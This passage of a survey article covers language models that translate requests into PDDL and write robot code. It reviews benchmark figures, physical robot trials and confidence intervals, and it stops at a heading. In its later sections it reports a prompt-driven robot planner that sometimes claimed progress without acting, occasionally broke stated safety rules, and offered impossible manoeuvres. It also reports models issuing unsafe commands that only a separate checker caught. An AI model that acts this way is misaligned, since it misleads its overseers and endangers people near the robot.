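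The same study tested translation on 13,203 descriptions from the Planetarium benchmark. Most models wrote files that parsed, but even the most accurate, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the intended problem only about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's files parsed most often but were among the least likely to match the intended problem.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured the three properties separately with newer models in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Each model received a correct domain file and a description of the problem, wrote a problem file, and could revise it twice after feedback. These are the results on up to 60 Planetarium problems per model, without a worked example in the prompt.

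| Model | File parses | Planner finds a plan | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best models now translate simple problems almost perfectly, but the descriptions in the test were close to PDDL in structure. Rosa and colleagues note that ordinary people write less tidily.

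Results were much worse on problems with durations and quantities. GPT-5.5's files passed every automatic check 98% of the time but matched the reference only 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7's did so 93% and 25% of the time. A match requires the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise, so a file that doesn't match may still be a reasonable version of the problem. Each model's true error rate is therefore somewhere between its failure rates on the two measures, and the automatic checks aren't enough to determine where.

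Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested informal requests in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They collected 90 goals from colleagues at their company, more than half from people who had never used PDDL. The models had to translate only the goal. Six models from 2025 were right 92% to 96% of the time, and only one response in the whole experiment had invalid syntax.

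Half of those goals could not be expressed in the domain supplied, and the right answer was to explain why. Each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45 requests. An earlier version of the prompt, without examples of inexpressible goals, produced many more such answers. Such errors are worrying in a robot. If a domain has no fact for "clean", a model might translate "put the clean mug in the cupboard" as `(in mug cupboard)`, and a plan that put a dirty mug in the cupboard would meet that goal.

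### Why a wrong goal is hard to notice

Suppose there are two mugs on the counter, the request is "put the mugs in the cupboard", and the model writes a goal that names only one of them. The planner returns a plan to open the cupboard, pick up that mug and place it inside. VAL accepts the plan, the robot carries it out successfully, and the software reports that the goal holds. Both checks use the formal goal, so neither detects that it omits part of the request. A person reading the plan would find no wrong step, because every step also belongs in the correct plan, so they would have to notice that the second mug is missing.

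A mistake about the starting state is more likely to be noticed than a wrong goal, which doesn't make any action fail. When the starting state is wrong, the planner finds no plan or the robot reaches for a mug that isn't there.

Rosa and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a critic, a language model that compares the file with the original description. People who inspected 24 of its verdicts agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Those verdicts came from the experiments with GPT-4.1-mini. A stronger critic should do better, but in the GPT-5.5 run in the table above, the critic and every other check accepted all 59 files, including four that differed in meaning from the reference.

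Feedback can also make a file worse. In one set of 60 problems, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% during the repairs. A model that has to satisfy a planner and a critic sometimes changes parts that were already right.

### Building the formal problem from images

A household robot has to work from camera images rather than a written description of the kitchen. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) points out that vision-language models make mistakes that matter for this work, such as miscounting rows or misjudging distances. They still seem to be better at describing a problem than at solving it. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) examined models that turn images and an instruction into a PDDL problem file for a planner. Its main finding, as Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Neurosymbolic Embodied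 Agents*, was that the models did much better this way than when they planned directly, and were held back mainly by failing to extract relations between objects from the images.

Albinhassan and colleagues built an agent that explores a home before it plans. *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for robots that move around a large building. Kamale and Berenson's system, PDDL-ART, writes an entire domain model from one demonstration. None of the three tests involved a physical robot, and the systems started with very different amounts of help.

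| System | Supplied in advance | Left to the models | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL-ART | One demonstration with images and exact object positions, a task description, names of actions and objects | All facts, action rules, the starting state and the goal | Six simulated tasks, ten trials each | 93% |
| UniPlan | A map of the building with photographs, and a domain model with 81 actions | The relevant objects, their states and the goal | 50 tasks in a software emulator, under four conditions | 84% |
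| Neurosymbolic agent | The action rules and a formal goal | Finding the objects, the starting state and the plan | 334 tasks in two household simulators | 90% to 99.5%, depending on model and simulator |

In PDDL-ART's tests, GPT-5.5's first drafts of the PDDL files were solvable in 82% of trials, but gave a plan that matched the demonstrated task in only 55%. Checks before execution raised these figures to 97% and 77%. After a simulated robot had run the plan and software had compared the run with the demonstration, the figures were 95% and 93%. The highest match rate therefore required a demonstration to compare against, which most household requests don't come with.

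GPT-5.5 working alone was the strongest competitor without a planner. It wrote out its reasoning and then a list of actions, which matched the task in 78% of trials. It did as well as PDDL-ART on three of the six tasks and fell behind mainly on changing an oil filter (30% against 80%) and changing the oil (60% against 90%). These differences are rough because each task had only ten trials. GPT-5.5 also saw images of the demonstration when it planned alone, so this comparison measures how well a model can reconstruct a plan more than how well it can invent one.

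UniPlan's emulator used photographs of a real building but assumed that the robot carried out every action perfectly. A language model planning alone, with the same map and images, solved about 40% of the tasks under three of the four conditions. Under the fourth, where doors were closed and the robot had one arm, it solved 17.5%, while UniPlan solved 84%. In this test, a robot can't open a door with an occupied hand, so a plan that has a one-armed robot pick up the mug before opening the cupboard would break the rules.

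That gap probably overstates how much current models need a planner. Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off for every method to keep responses fast, whereas the models that did impressively in Corrêa and colleagues' study reason at length. Switching reasoning on would also make the robot wait longer. UniPlan spent about 21 seconds on language model calls and less than a second on the symbolic search.

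The search is this fast only because software first shrinks the map to the places that matter for the task. In tests with closed doors and one arm, using the full map raised average planning time from 0.4 to 48 seconds, and some searches hit the five-minute limit. When the language model had to write the whole problem file, including the layout of the building, success with closed doors fell to 31%. Ordinary software can copy a map into PDDL without error, so there is little reason to give that job to a language model.

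About 16% of UniPlan's attempts failed. Most commonly, in 7.5% of attempts, the model found the right objects but described their states wrongly, which typically left the planner with no solution. The model misunderstood the instruction in only 2% of attempts.

Albinhassan and colleagues use the domain model while the language model is writing. At each point, software allows only continuations that spell out an action whose preconditions hold. While the cupboard is closed, for example, the language model can't write "place the mug in the cupboard". A search procedure then compares possible sequences, looking for one that reaches the goal.

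With a 27-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, blocking invalid actions alone gave 32% success, the search alone gave 29%, and the two together gave 95.5%. Blocking invalid actions isn't enough because the model can still repeat valid ones, such as opening and closing a cupboard, without making progress. Without the blocking, the search runs out of time trying impossible actions. In VirtualHome, the easier simulator, either part alone reached about 99%.

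A 4-billion-parameter model solved 90% of the ALFWorld tasks with this method, while the 27-billion-parameter model solved 27% when it chose each action directly from the camera image. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, solved 51% of the tasks in ALFWorld and 91% in VirtualHome without any planner, so part of the method's benefit comes from compensating for weak models. The main comparison omits the obvious alternative of passing the finished problem to an ordinary planner.

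Most of the agent's remaining failures were in perception. For example, it sometimes overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop, and rules about actions can't add an undetected object to the plan. The agent also received its goal in formal notation, so these high scores don't account for errors in translating a request into that notation.

### Planners written for a single task

Code-as-Symbolic-Planner needs no domain model. The language model writes a new search program for each problem. Chen and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks with 140 problems each, giving it a full text description of the scene and each robot's abilities. The number in brackets in the table is the best result any competing method achieved with the same model. Competing methods included writing plans directly and writing programs without the guidance.

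| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing boxes between robot arms | 74% (77%) | 52% (67%) | 82% (76%) |
| Stacking blocks | 48% (1%) | 42% (1%) | 28% (0%) |
| Sharing heavy boxes between robots | 18% (20%) | 86% (76%) | 6% (3%) |
| Visiting places on a grid | 64% (47%) | 79% (36%) | 64% (41%) |
| Steering racecars around obstacles | 59% (38%) | 74% (40%) | 51% (37%) |
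| Arranging boxes in a shape | 41% (37%) | 51% (15%) | 36% (6%) |
| Flying drones through a hole | 62% (46%) | 64% (44%) | 56% (29%) |

The method beat the best single competing method by an average of 24 percentage points, but lost in three of the 21 comparisons. It lost two of those to OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which also writes and runs code. In the third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better at passing boxes when it answered the question directly.

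A search program doesn't guarantee success. GPT-4o scored only 18% on heavy boxes, for example. Chen and colleagues stopped any program after 50 seconds, and some ran out of time on the largest problems. The model also writes a program to check its answers. This checker could repeat the model's mistakes, but it was still useful, since GPT-4o's average fell from 52% to 43% without it.

These models are old, and a newer one has done much better at block stacking. GPT-4o almost never solved such a puzzle directly, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 puzzles, many of them far larger. Newer models may also need less prompting to write a proper search program, in which case the guidance would help less.

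Chen and colleagues also tried the box-passing task with simulated arms in three dimensions, where a detector had to find the boxes and a box could slip from the gripper. Over 20 runs, the method succeeded in every run with three arms and in 95% of runs with six. Plans that the model wrote directly succeeded in 20% of runs with three arms and in none with six. On two physical arms, the search programs succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 70% for code written without the guidance and 45% for direct plans.

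## Trials of generated code on physical robots

A trial on a physical robot succeeds only if the generated code, the perception software, the camera position and the grip all work in the same attempt. Someone then has to reset the objects before the next attempt. Physical trials are therefore the most relevant evidence about generated code but also the scarcest, and some of what is presented as such evidence is video.

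### Demonstrations without a count

Liang and colleagues demonstrated Code as Policies on several real robots in 2022. The robots rearranged objects on a table, drew shapes, and fetched and carried objects in a kitchen. The researchers reported no success rates for these trials. All the percentages in their comparison with CLIPort and the plain-language planner come from simulated tasks with blocks and bowls.

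The demonstrations showed that one way of prompting could work on robots with different bodies and functions, without training for each robot. A demonstration leaves out the number of failed attempts that came before it. The paper's abstract accurately describes the method as "demonstrated across multiple real robot platforms", but readers can easily mistake this for a claim about reliability. Without such figures, later researchers also lacked a physical baseline. To test whether a new method beats code as policies on hardware, they have to rebuild the old one with their own choice of language model, primitives and examples, and those choices may determine the result.

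Christopher Mower and colleagues connected a language model to the Robot Operating System (ROS), the most widely used software for controlling robots, so that one system could work with robots from many manufacturers. The system breaks a written command such as "take the green block and put it on the black shelf" into smaller steps and sends them one at a time as ROS commands. It can also learn new skills by imitation and refine them using feedback from people or the surroundings. According to Moneycab's *Endlich Klartext für Roboter*, most of the robots in the tests carried out their commands correctly. The article does not give the number of attempts, so it is hard to judge how reliable the system is. Mower and colleagues have published their code, so other laboratories can measure the success rate themselves.

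The latest general-purpose models have brought a new wave of videos. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five iterations. The final painting shows what the model can do with several tries and a patient owner, but not how well it does on the first try, which a household would want to know.

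### What a handful of trials can establish

Suppose a robot puts a mug in a cupboard in nine of ten trials. Its true success rate might be 90%, but a robot with a rate of 70% would also do this well fairly often. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates the interval directly from the probabilities of each possible number of successes. For k successes in n trials, the lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which k or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would.

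When every trial succeeds, the upper end is 100% and the lower end has a simple formula:

lower end = 0.025^(1/n).

If a robot succeeds in all three of three trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate has a lower end of 29%. The lower end rises to 69% for ten successes in ten trials and 86% for 25 in 25. A robot would need 72 successes in a row to raise it to 95%, and 368 to raise it to 99%. In NVIDIA's example, a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts, and the interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%.

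Few physical experiments come near those numbers, because real-world testing is slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 program a real robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The tasks included connecting to the robot's video and laser sensors, writing a program for steering it by hand, tracking its path and detecting the ball. These tasks take human engineers a long time, so it made sense to measure how long each one took the model. But Anthropic ran only three trials, and a program that fails more often than it works could still succeed three times in a row.

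The intervals also assume that the trials are independent, and they apply only to the conditions of the test.

### A small model on a Franka arm

Fu and colleagues report the clearest figures for generated code on physical robots. They controlled a Franka arm, a common research robot, with programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the small model they had trained by trial and error in simulation. Each figure in the table comes from 25 trials, and the ranges are 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from those counts.

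| Task | Before training | After training | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 24% (9–45%) | 84% (64–95%) | 92% (74–99%) |
| Stacking two cubes | 12% (3–31%) | 76% (55–91%) | 84% (64–95%) |

The improvement from training is far too large to be luck. The remaining gap between the model and the human programmers is two trials out of 25 on each task, which is too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size.

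Practice in a simulator carried over well even though simulated and real contact differ, probably because the model had practised writing programs and never learned any movements. Fu and colleagues designed their primitives to work both in simulation and on physical robots. A program that grasps the red cube before trying to place it is correct in both settings, and the functions underneath handle the real camera and joints. The untrained model left out the grasp in one program, which is a mistake of logic that a model can learn to avoid in a simulator.

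Stacking went better on the real arm than in simulation, where the trained model succeeded 44% of the time and human-written code 73%. Perhaps the real camera gave better position estimates than the simulated one. There seems to be no fixed discount for converting a simulated score into a physical one.

These figures cover one small model and two tasks with cubes. Fu and colleagues also demonstrated CaP-Agent0, their more elaborate agent, on physical robots, but gave no success rates. Their abstract claims near-human reliability for it on several tasks "in simulation and on real embodiments". The counts support the claim for simulation, but the physical demonstrations, like the videos of 2022, don't show how often the robot succeeds.

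### When the task depends on friction

A cube held firmly between two fingers moves with the gripper, but a pushed object slides, turns and stops according to friction. Researchers at Nvidia tested three coding agents on Push-T, a standard task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot's Kimi Code, running Kimi K2.6. The Decoder's *nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through ai coding agents* reports that all three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. The researchers blamed friction, the robot's dynamics and the way the objects moved.

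Together with the Franka results, this suggests that generated code transfers well when its errors are logical, and badly when success depends on physical quantities that the simulator only approximates. In the mug task, opening the door before picking up the mug is a matter of logic, while pulling a sticky door without jerking it depends on friction.

In the same project, ENPIRE, one agent took about five hours to develop a solution that reached full success on Push-T, and eight agents took about two. For inserting a pin, the time fell from more than 90 minutes to roughly 40. Using eight times as many agents therefore cut the wait by a little more than half, which is worthwhile only if the agents' time is much less valuable than that of the people waiting.

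### Code that sets up its own camera

In the experiments so far, engineers had already given the software the camera's position. In *ModuLoop* (Yoon, Lee and Sim, 2026), GPT-4o wrote the code to work this out. A camera reports an object's position relative to itself, but the arm needs the position relative to its own base. Hand-eye calibration finds the conversion between the two. An error in this conversion shifts every object's computed position by the same amount, and a reader can't detect it from a line such as `grasp(mug)`.

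A UR3 arm with a printed marker on its tip faced a depth camera 1.3 metres away. The arm moved to a series of points, the camera located the marker at each one, and the code computed the conversion that best fitted the two lists of positions.

To find points that the arm can reach safely, the language model proposes candidates. A calculation of joint angles discards the impossible ones, and a simulator sorts the rest into points that are reachable, points that cause a collision and points that the arm fails to reach. The model then uses these results to propose more. Points chosen by geometry alone were right 57% of the time. Checking them against the joint-angle calculation on the real robot raised this to 83%, and the full procedure with the simulator reached 100%.

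The model then splits the job into subtasks, writes a block of code for each and joins the blocks into one script, which runs on the real robot. If the script crashes, the model adds lines that print useful information, runs it again and uses the output to repair it. In one case, the script called a function that the installed version of an image-processing library did not have. The added lines printed the version number and the available functions, and the model switched to the older name. If the script runs but the calibration is inaccurate, the model looks for a cause in the measurements. It corrected one such script by aligning the depth image with the colour image and filtering out noise. The loop ends when the error is below 2 cm, or in failure after ten attempts.

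Yoon and colleagues also ran Code as Policies on the same task, which provides some of the physical evidence that the original paper lacked. With a full set of ready-made functions, its code ran without errors in 90% of cases, but the average calibration error was 3.8 cm, almost twice the limit. They list no results for a version with only basic robot control functions. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which was never meant to revise its code after seeing the result. Even so, an error that large may cause a gripper to miss the handle of the mug.

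Yoon and colleagues report that ModuLoop achieved high accuracy on calibration and on a later pick-and-place task. Engineers can use the printed diagnostics to review a run afterwards, but the robot executes each new draft of the code before anyone has read it. The points the arm will visit have passed a check in simulation, but the code that sends it there has not. This is sensible for a small arm in a fenced-off corner of a laboratory. In a kitchen, the robot would need a limit on speed and force that the generated code can't change.

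### One move at a time, or tools the model wrote

Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that tests AI models on real robots, came closest to physically testing the trade-off between restriction and freedom. Its founders complain in their Y Combinator launch post that demonstration videos show robots doing karate kicks and baking bread, but nobody knows how capable the robots really are.

In November 2026, Robocurve compared two harnesses. In one, the model could send only one fixed move command per turn. In the other, it could write its own motion tools and send several moves at once. The average score was 66% in the restricted harness and 97% in the open one, across 120 trials each.

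Those scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates, and the Clopper-Pearson method doesn't apply to them. A rough limit is still possible. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), so the margin of error is at most about

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

With 120 trials, the margin is 9 percentage points either way for the restricted harness and 3 for the open one. The 31-point difference is much larger than either margin.

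The margins apply only to the six tasks Robocurve used, which were the easiest in its set. At 97%, the open harness had almost no room to improve. On harder tasks the gap could grow, because there would be more use for self-written tools, or shrink, because both harnesses would fail. The benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026), which combines simulated and real tests, includes insertion tasks in which a small error in the arm's path can prevent success. Sending several moves without looking in between may work poorly on such tasks.

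Robocurve then asked how much of the advantage came from the freedom to write tools and how much from the tools themselves. It put the motion tools the model had written through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into the restricted harness and allowed several moves per turn. The task was to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong gives the results for OpenAI's Astra, which made ten attempts under each set of controls with the same limit on model calls.

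| | Original controls | With the added tools and several moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 19–81% | 69–100% |
| Median time per attempt | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of the model per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The two intervals overlap, but if the controls were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The drop in cost is more striking than the improvement in success rate. Half of the original attempts failed, so each success cost about $329, compared with $12.72 afterwards.

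Part of the explanation is that a fixed limit on calls allows fewer moves when each call makes only one, so some of the original failures may have come from running out of calls with a bottle still on its side. Cost also fell much more than time did. A model usually has to process the earlier images and messages again at every turn, so adding turns raises the cost faster than the time.

### Whether people can review the tools first

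In this follow-up, the improved harness still restricted Astra to a fixed set of tools that existed before the attempts. A person could have read that set once, line by line, before the first bottle. On this task, the fixed tools were enough for a perfect score, so Astra did not need the freedom to write code during the attempts.

Each move command in the original harness was easy to read but did not show what the next would be, so a supervisor would have had to follow the arm one small step at a time for a quarter of an hour. A batch of several moves that calls familiar tools looks more like a plan, so the original harness was not necessarily the more transparent of the two. The restriction had large drawbacks and did little to make the robot's behavior easier to inspect.

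Robocurve's results should be generalised with caution, because it tested only one task, with ten attempts, and changed both the tools and the number of moves per turn, so the results don't show which change produced the benefit. If most of it came from sending several moves per turn, the tools hardly matter, and a designer could keep the plain move command and allow more moves. The tools also existed only because the model had been free to write them in the other harness. A developer who follows this route still has to let unreviewed code move a real arm for a period, as ACE-CaP did while developing its programs, before freezing them.

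Evidence from simulation broadly supports the same conclusion. *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* describes robot code that an automated search improved and then froze, so the robot ran without a language model. The frozen code succeeded in 490 of 700 attempts (70%) across seven tasks. During the search, five of the tasks reached the maximum training score, while the score for assembling a nut stayed close to zero. Code that people can review in advance may therefore keep nearly all the benefit on some tasks and almost none on others, a difference that the average success rate doesn't show.

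A reviewer should also ask what else the new tools allow. Astra's tools let it adjust the arm's speed as well as send several moves. A speed limit slows the work, but it also gives a person time to pull a hand away or press the stop button. Success rates and costs don't show the loss of such a limit, because a faster arm that hits nobody in ten attempts looks like an improvement. Laurente-Ticong advises companies that try new control software to leave the machine's safety limits unchanged. Those limits are safest in the controller below the tools, where neither the model nor a reviewer can remove them by accident.

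### Cost and speed beside a trained robot model

Standing up three bottles took four minutes, while most people would do it in a few seconds. Understanding Robots notes that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which makes it far too slow for most robotics tasks. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, adds that it reacts poorly to sudden changes and is much too large to run on the robot. He says a robot would probably still need a small local model for when the internet connection fails.

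In Nvidia's tests on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the vision-language-action models π0.5 and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy made decisions faster than the language model GPT-6 Astra but succeeded less often, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). They took only milliseconds per decision and succeeded in 28.0% and 36.8% of attempts, respectively. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly, at about 18.6 seconds per decision and $1.96 per success. In a continuous Codex session, it succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, at $36.40 per success.

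The last step is expensive. In 100 attempts, the Codex session would produce between eight and nine more successes than direct steering and cost roughly $2,600 more, or about $300 for each extra success. The figure is higher if the published prices don't already include failed attempts. In Robocurve's bottle trials, the version with more tools was far cheaper. The two results are compatible if cost depends mainly on how much the model reads and writes. Robocurve's tools replaced many calls with a few, whereas Nvidia's agent used about 31 million tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per success.

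Prices per success also leave out the cost of preparing each system. Developers of a trained robot model pay for demonstrations and training before its first attempt, and later attempts cost almost nothing. Developers of a generated program that is tested and then frozen also pay mostly at the start, but for agent time instead of demonstrations. Only a model that reasons anew before every movement continues to cost money for each mug. For a job repeated thousands of times, this favours the trained model and the frozen program, and of these two, a person can read only the program.

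### Outside the laboratory

All the trials with counts described so far were experiments in which researchers chose the tasks and reset the objects. Moneycab writes that the system of Mower and colleagues could work in public spaces, homes and offices without specialists to program it, which is a claim about what the design would permit. According to unwire.hk, Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also runs a robotics company, told reporters that robotics firms have an advantage that AI laboratories may lack, because their robots have already gained experience working in factories and similar places.

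Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars, citing a 2026 publication from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Mars suits inspectable plans unusually well because radio signals take minutes to arrive and nobody can steer the rover live. Its operators have to prepare each drive in advance and have good reason to check it. A kitchen suits such plans less well, because a person is waiting, the scene keeps changing and there is no team of engineers to read them.

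Laurente-Ticong suggests that companies test whether such a system works on their own premises by counting the items the robot places correctly per hour, adding up the cost, including failed attempts, and recording how often an employee has to move an object or restart the robot. The record of interventions would be the most informative for a household robot, because the person who has to intervene is the one who bought the robot to avoid such work.

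## Trials of planner-checked and unchecked language models on physical robots

In simulation, language models completed many more tasks when a symbolic planner checked their actions, but the simulator supplied the true state of every object. A physical robot has to get those facts from its cameras, and an action that satisfies every precondition can still fail, for example if the robot drops a mug. Few researchers have tested checked and unchecked models on the same physical robot, and their trials are small.

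### Ten tasks for a four-legged robot

Byrd and colleagues tested SCLPlan, their combination of a planner and a language model, on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. GPT-4o could choose from eight actions, including moving to an object, picking it up, placing it in a container and speaking to a person. Boston Dynamics' own software handled the walking and grasping. Byrd and colleagues tried ten tasks with the full system and three reduced versions, and report one outcome for each combination of task and version.

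| Task | Full system | Model with precondition checks | Model alone | Planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect every item it finds in the red container | Done | Done | Failed | Done |
| Lift two objects and set them down again | Done | Done | Failed | Failed |
| Visit each object in turn | Done | Done | Done | Failed |
| Pick up the bag | Done | Done | Failed | Done |
| Apple into the red container, then a look at the bag | Done | Done | Failed | Failed |
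| Bag and apple into the red container | Done | Failed | Done | Done |
| Carry the can to the traffic cone and let go of it | Done | Done | Failed | Failed |
| Apple into the red container, bag dropped by the cone | Done | Failed | Done | Failed |
| Blue bag into the red container | Done | Failed | Done | Failed |
| Blue bag beside the cone, with a hint that a person knows about it | Done | Done | Done | Failed |
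| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

Ten successes in ten attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100%. The intervals for the other versions are 35% to 93% for the checked model, 19% to 81% for the model alone and 7% to 65% for the planner alone. Even these ranges are optimistic, because calculating them requires assuming that the ten tasks are a random sample of what people might ask, and Byrd and colleagues chose the tasks partly to show the benefits of a combined system.

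All four versions attempted the same tasks, so a paired test can make better use of the data. It ignores the tasks on which two versions had the same outcome. If the two are equally good, each remaining task is like a coin toss. The probability that all d of those tasks favour the same version is then

p = 2 × (1/2)^d.

The full system did better than the model alone on five tasks and worse on none (p ≈ 0.06). Its lead was three tasks over the checked model (p = 0.25) and seven over the planner alone (p ≈ 0.02). Only the lead over the planner alone is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The conclusion in the paper's discussion that pure language models "consistently fail" on specialised systems is too strong, since GPT-4o alone completed half the tasks.

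The effect of the precondition checks alone is even less certain. The checked model completed five tasks that the unchecked model failed, but failed three that the unchecked model completed, a split that could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.73). Those three tasks all involved both a bag and the red container. Perhaps a precondition was wrong, or the perception software missed a fact and the planner blocked an action that would have worked. The robot might also have dropped something, or GPT-4o might have chosen a bad action on that run. One run per task is too few to tell these explanations apart. Five runs of each would have helped a lot, although Byrd and colleagues point out that setting up and judging each physical run is laborious.

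Some of the planner's own failures are easier to explain, because a basic PDDL goal describes only the final state. A robot that visits every object in turn ends up next to just one of them, and a robot that picks up two objects and puts them down again may end up back where it started. The planner probably had no suitable goal for either task.

### Bargaining for a bag

In the last task in the table, a person offered Spot the missing bag in return for a drink. The robot had to ask about the bag, fetch the drink, return for the bag and take it to the traffic cone.

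A symbolic planner can't produce this sequence from the starting state. Each action in a domain model has fixed effects, and nobody could list the effects of speaking to a person before hearing the reply. An engineer could add an action that exchanges a drink for a bag, but only after hearing the offer, and the next person might ask for an apple or refuse. GPT-4o could read the reply and make bringing the drink a new subtask.

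All three versions with a language model completed this task, including the one without checks. The result is therefore a good example of what the language model contributes, but it provides no evidence that the checks help.

### Rules that only the prompt contains

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), Lima, Vinci and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence gave a robot similar rules without any software to enforce them. They used OpenAI's o3 as the planner. Its prompt describes the robot, its sensors, its actions and its rules in ordinary language, including a rule to retract the arm before driving. The model writes a short plan, requests a list of current facts, carries out one action and checks for unexpected events, then continues in the same way. Another language model reads the log to judge whether the robot has made a real attempt at the task, because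 o3 sometimes described what to do but took no action.

Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm, worked in a room with three tables. Lima and colleagues describe the runs but give no success rates. In the first experiment, they told the robot to put a multimeter in a box and bring the box to table 2. Most runs followed a sensible plan, but the robot sometimes set things down without checking for free space.

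The second request was for "any tool I can use to screw with". The model chose a screwdriver over a power drill because it was lighter, although the prompt included a warning that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. The model then detected that the arm could no longer move, and waited. When the user released the stop and asked for the drill instead, the robot picked it up.

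In the third experiment, the model planned well. The robot had to carry a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2, and a rule prohibited it from placing objects on a table it had not looked at. The robot had to turn its arm to look at a table, and doing so while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out. The robot therefore inspected table 2 before collecting the box.

The fourth instruction was to bring every object in the room to table 2. The robot used the box to carry several things at once and collected a bleach bottle that the prompt had not mentioned. It put the box down on table 2 without looking at the table again, which worked because there was plenty of free space. Lifting the bleach bottle pulled a cable tight and triggered the emergency stop, and the robot continued after a person helped.

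The model also checked for events irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the prompt did not fix this. Lima and colleagues had to state safety rules in several parts of the prompt, and the model still occasionally broke one on long tasks.

Moving the system to Valdemar, an agricultural robot, took about a day and involved rewriting parts of the prompt and connecting the same tools to the new robot's interface. The abstract describes deployment on two physical robots, but the Valdemar experiments took place in simulation, where the robot scanned plants at five locations without trouble. It also interrupted another job to recharge, but it could do so only between actions. If the battery had run low just after a long drive began, the robot would have kept driving.

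### What each design shows and prevents

A domain model can easily express the rule about unseen tables. In the invented version below, `seen` means that the robot has looked at a table since it last put something there.

```lisp
(:action look-at
  :parameters (?t)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?t) (not (carrying-full-box)))
  :effect (seen ?t))

(:action put-on
  :parameters (?x ?t)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?t) (holding ?x) (seen ?t))
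  :effect (and (on ?x ?t) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (seen ?t))))
```

With these two actions, a planner can't return a plan that puts the box on an unseen table. Each placement also cancels the earlier look, so the robot has to look again before the next placement. This would have stopped the robot from relying on an old view if it had put something on the table since looking, but not if a person had left a cup there, because the planner would still treat the table as seen.

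The same kind of rule would not have prevented the failure with the screwdriver, because picking up a screwdriver from a table is a valid action in almost any domain model. The fault was in the arm's path. Software that checks the path for collisions would be a better remedy than a rule forbidding the robot to pick up screwdrivers.

The German system is easier for an ordinary person to follow. It writes its plan in plain language and can explain aloud what it is doing, as it did when a visitor asked Valdemar to demonstrate a scan. However, its next action doesn't have to match the plan, and its explanations can be wrong. After correctly refusing to do a somersault, the robot offered driving manoeuvres that were also impossible.

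SCLPlan's rules are harder to read, but they restrict what the robot does. On Spot, however, only 25% of the actions came from plans for the whole task, which a person could have read before the robot moved. GPT-4o chose 49% of the actions one at a time, and the planner inserted the other 26% to satisfy missing preconditions.

The German system's design enforced one restriction, which was that the model could call only the functions in the robot's interface. When someone asked the robot to fly to Paris, the model had no function for flying. Lima and colleagues credit this restriction with keeping the robot's behaviour safe when people gave it impossible commands. But the restriction applies to single actions, so it doesn't prevent the model from telling the robot to place a box on a table that has no room.

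*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) more directly compares informing a model with enforcing rules on it. A language model that had the list of the robots' skills still issued unsafe commands 23% to 29% of the time. A conventional program that checked every command before execution caught all the faults in the tests. In live runs in the simulator Gazebo, the researchers inserted eight faulty commands. The program refused all eight. Without it, all eight went through and six made a robot move. Because the runs were simulated, the result concerns the commands and doesn't depend on the quality of real sensors.

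A planner enforces only the rules it receives. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a classical planner produced a block-stacking plan that broke a rule about the order of two steps, presumably because its problem description did not include the rule. In a single demonstration on a small physical arm, a plan with the same violation caused a collision, while a plan from a language model that the researchers had trained to respect such rules did not.

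### Checking the result as well as the plan

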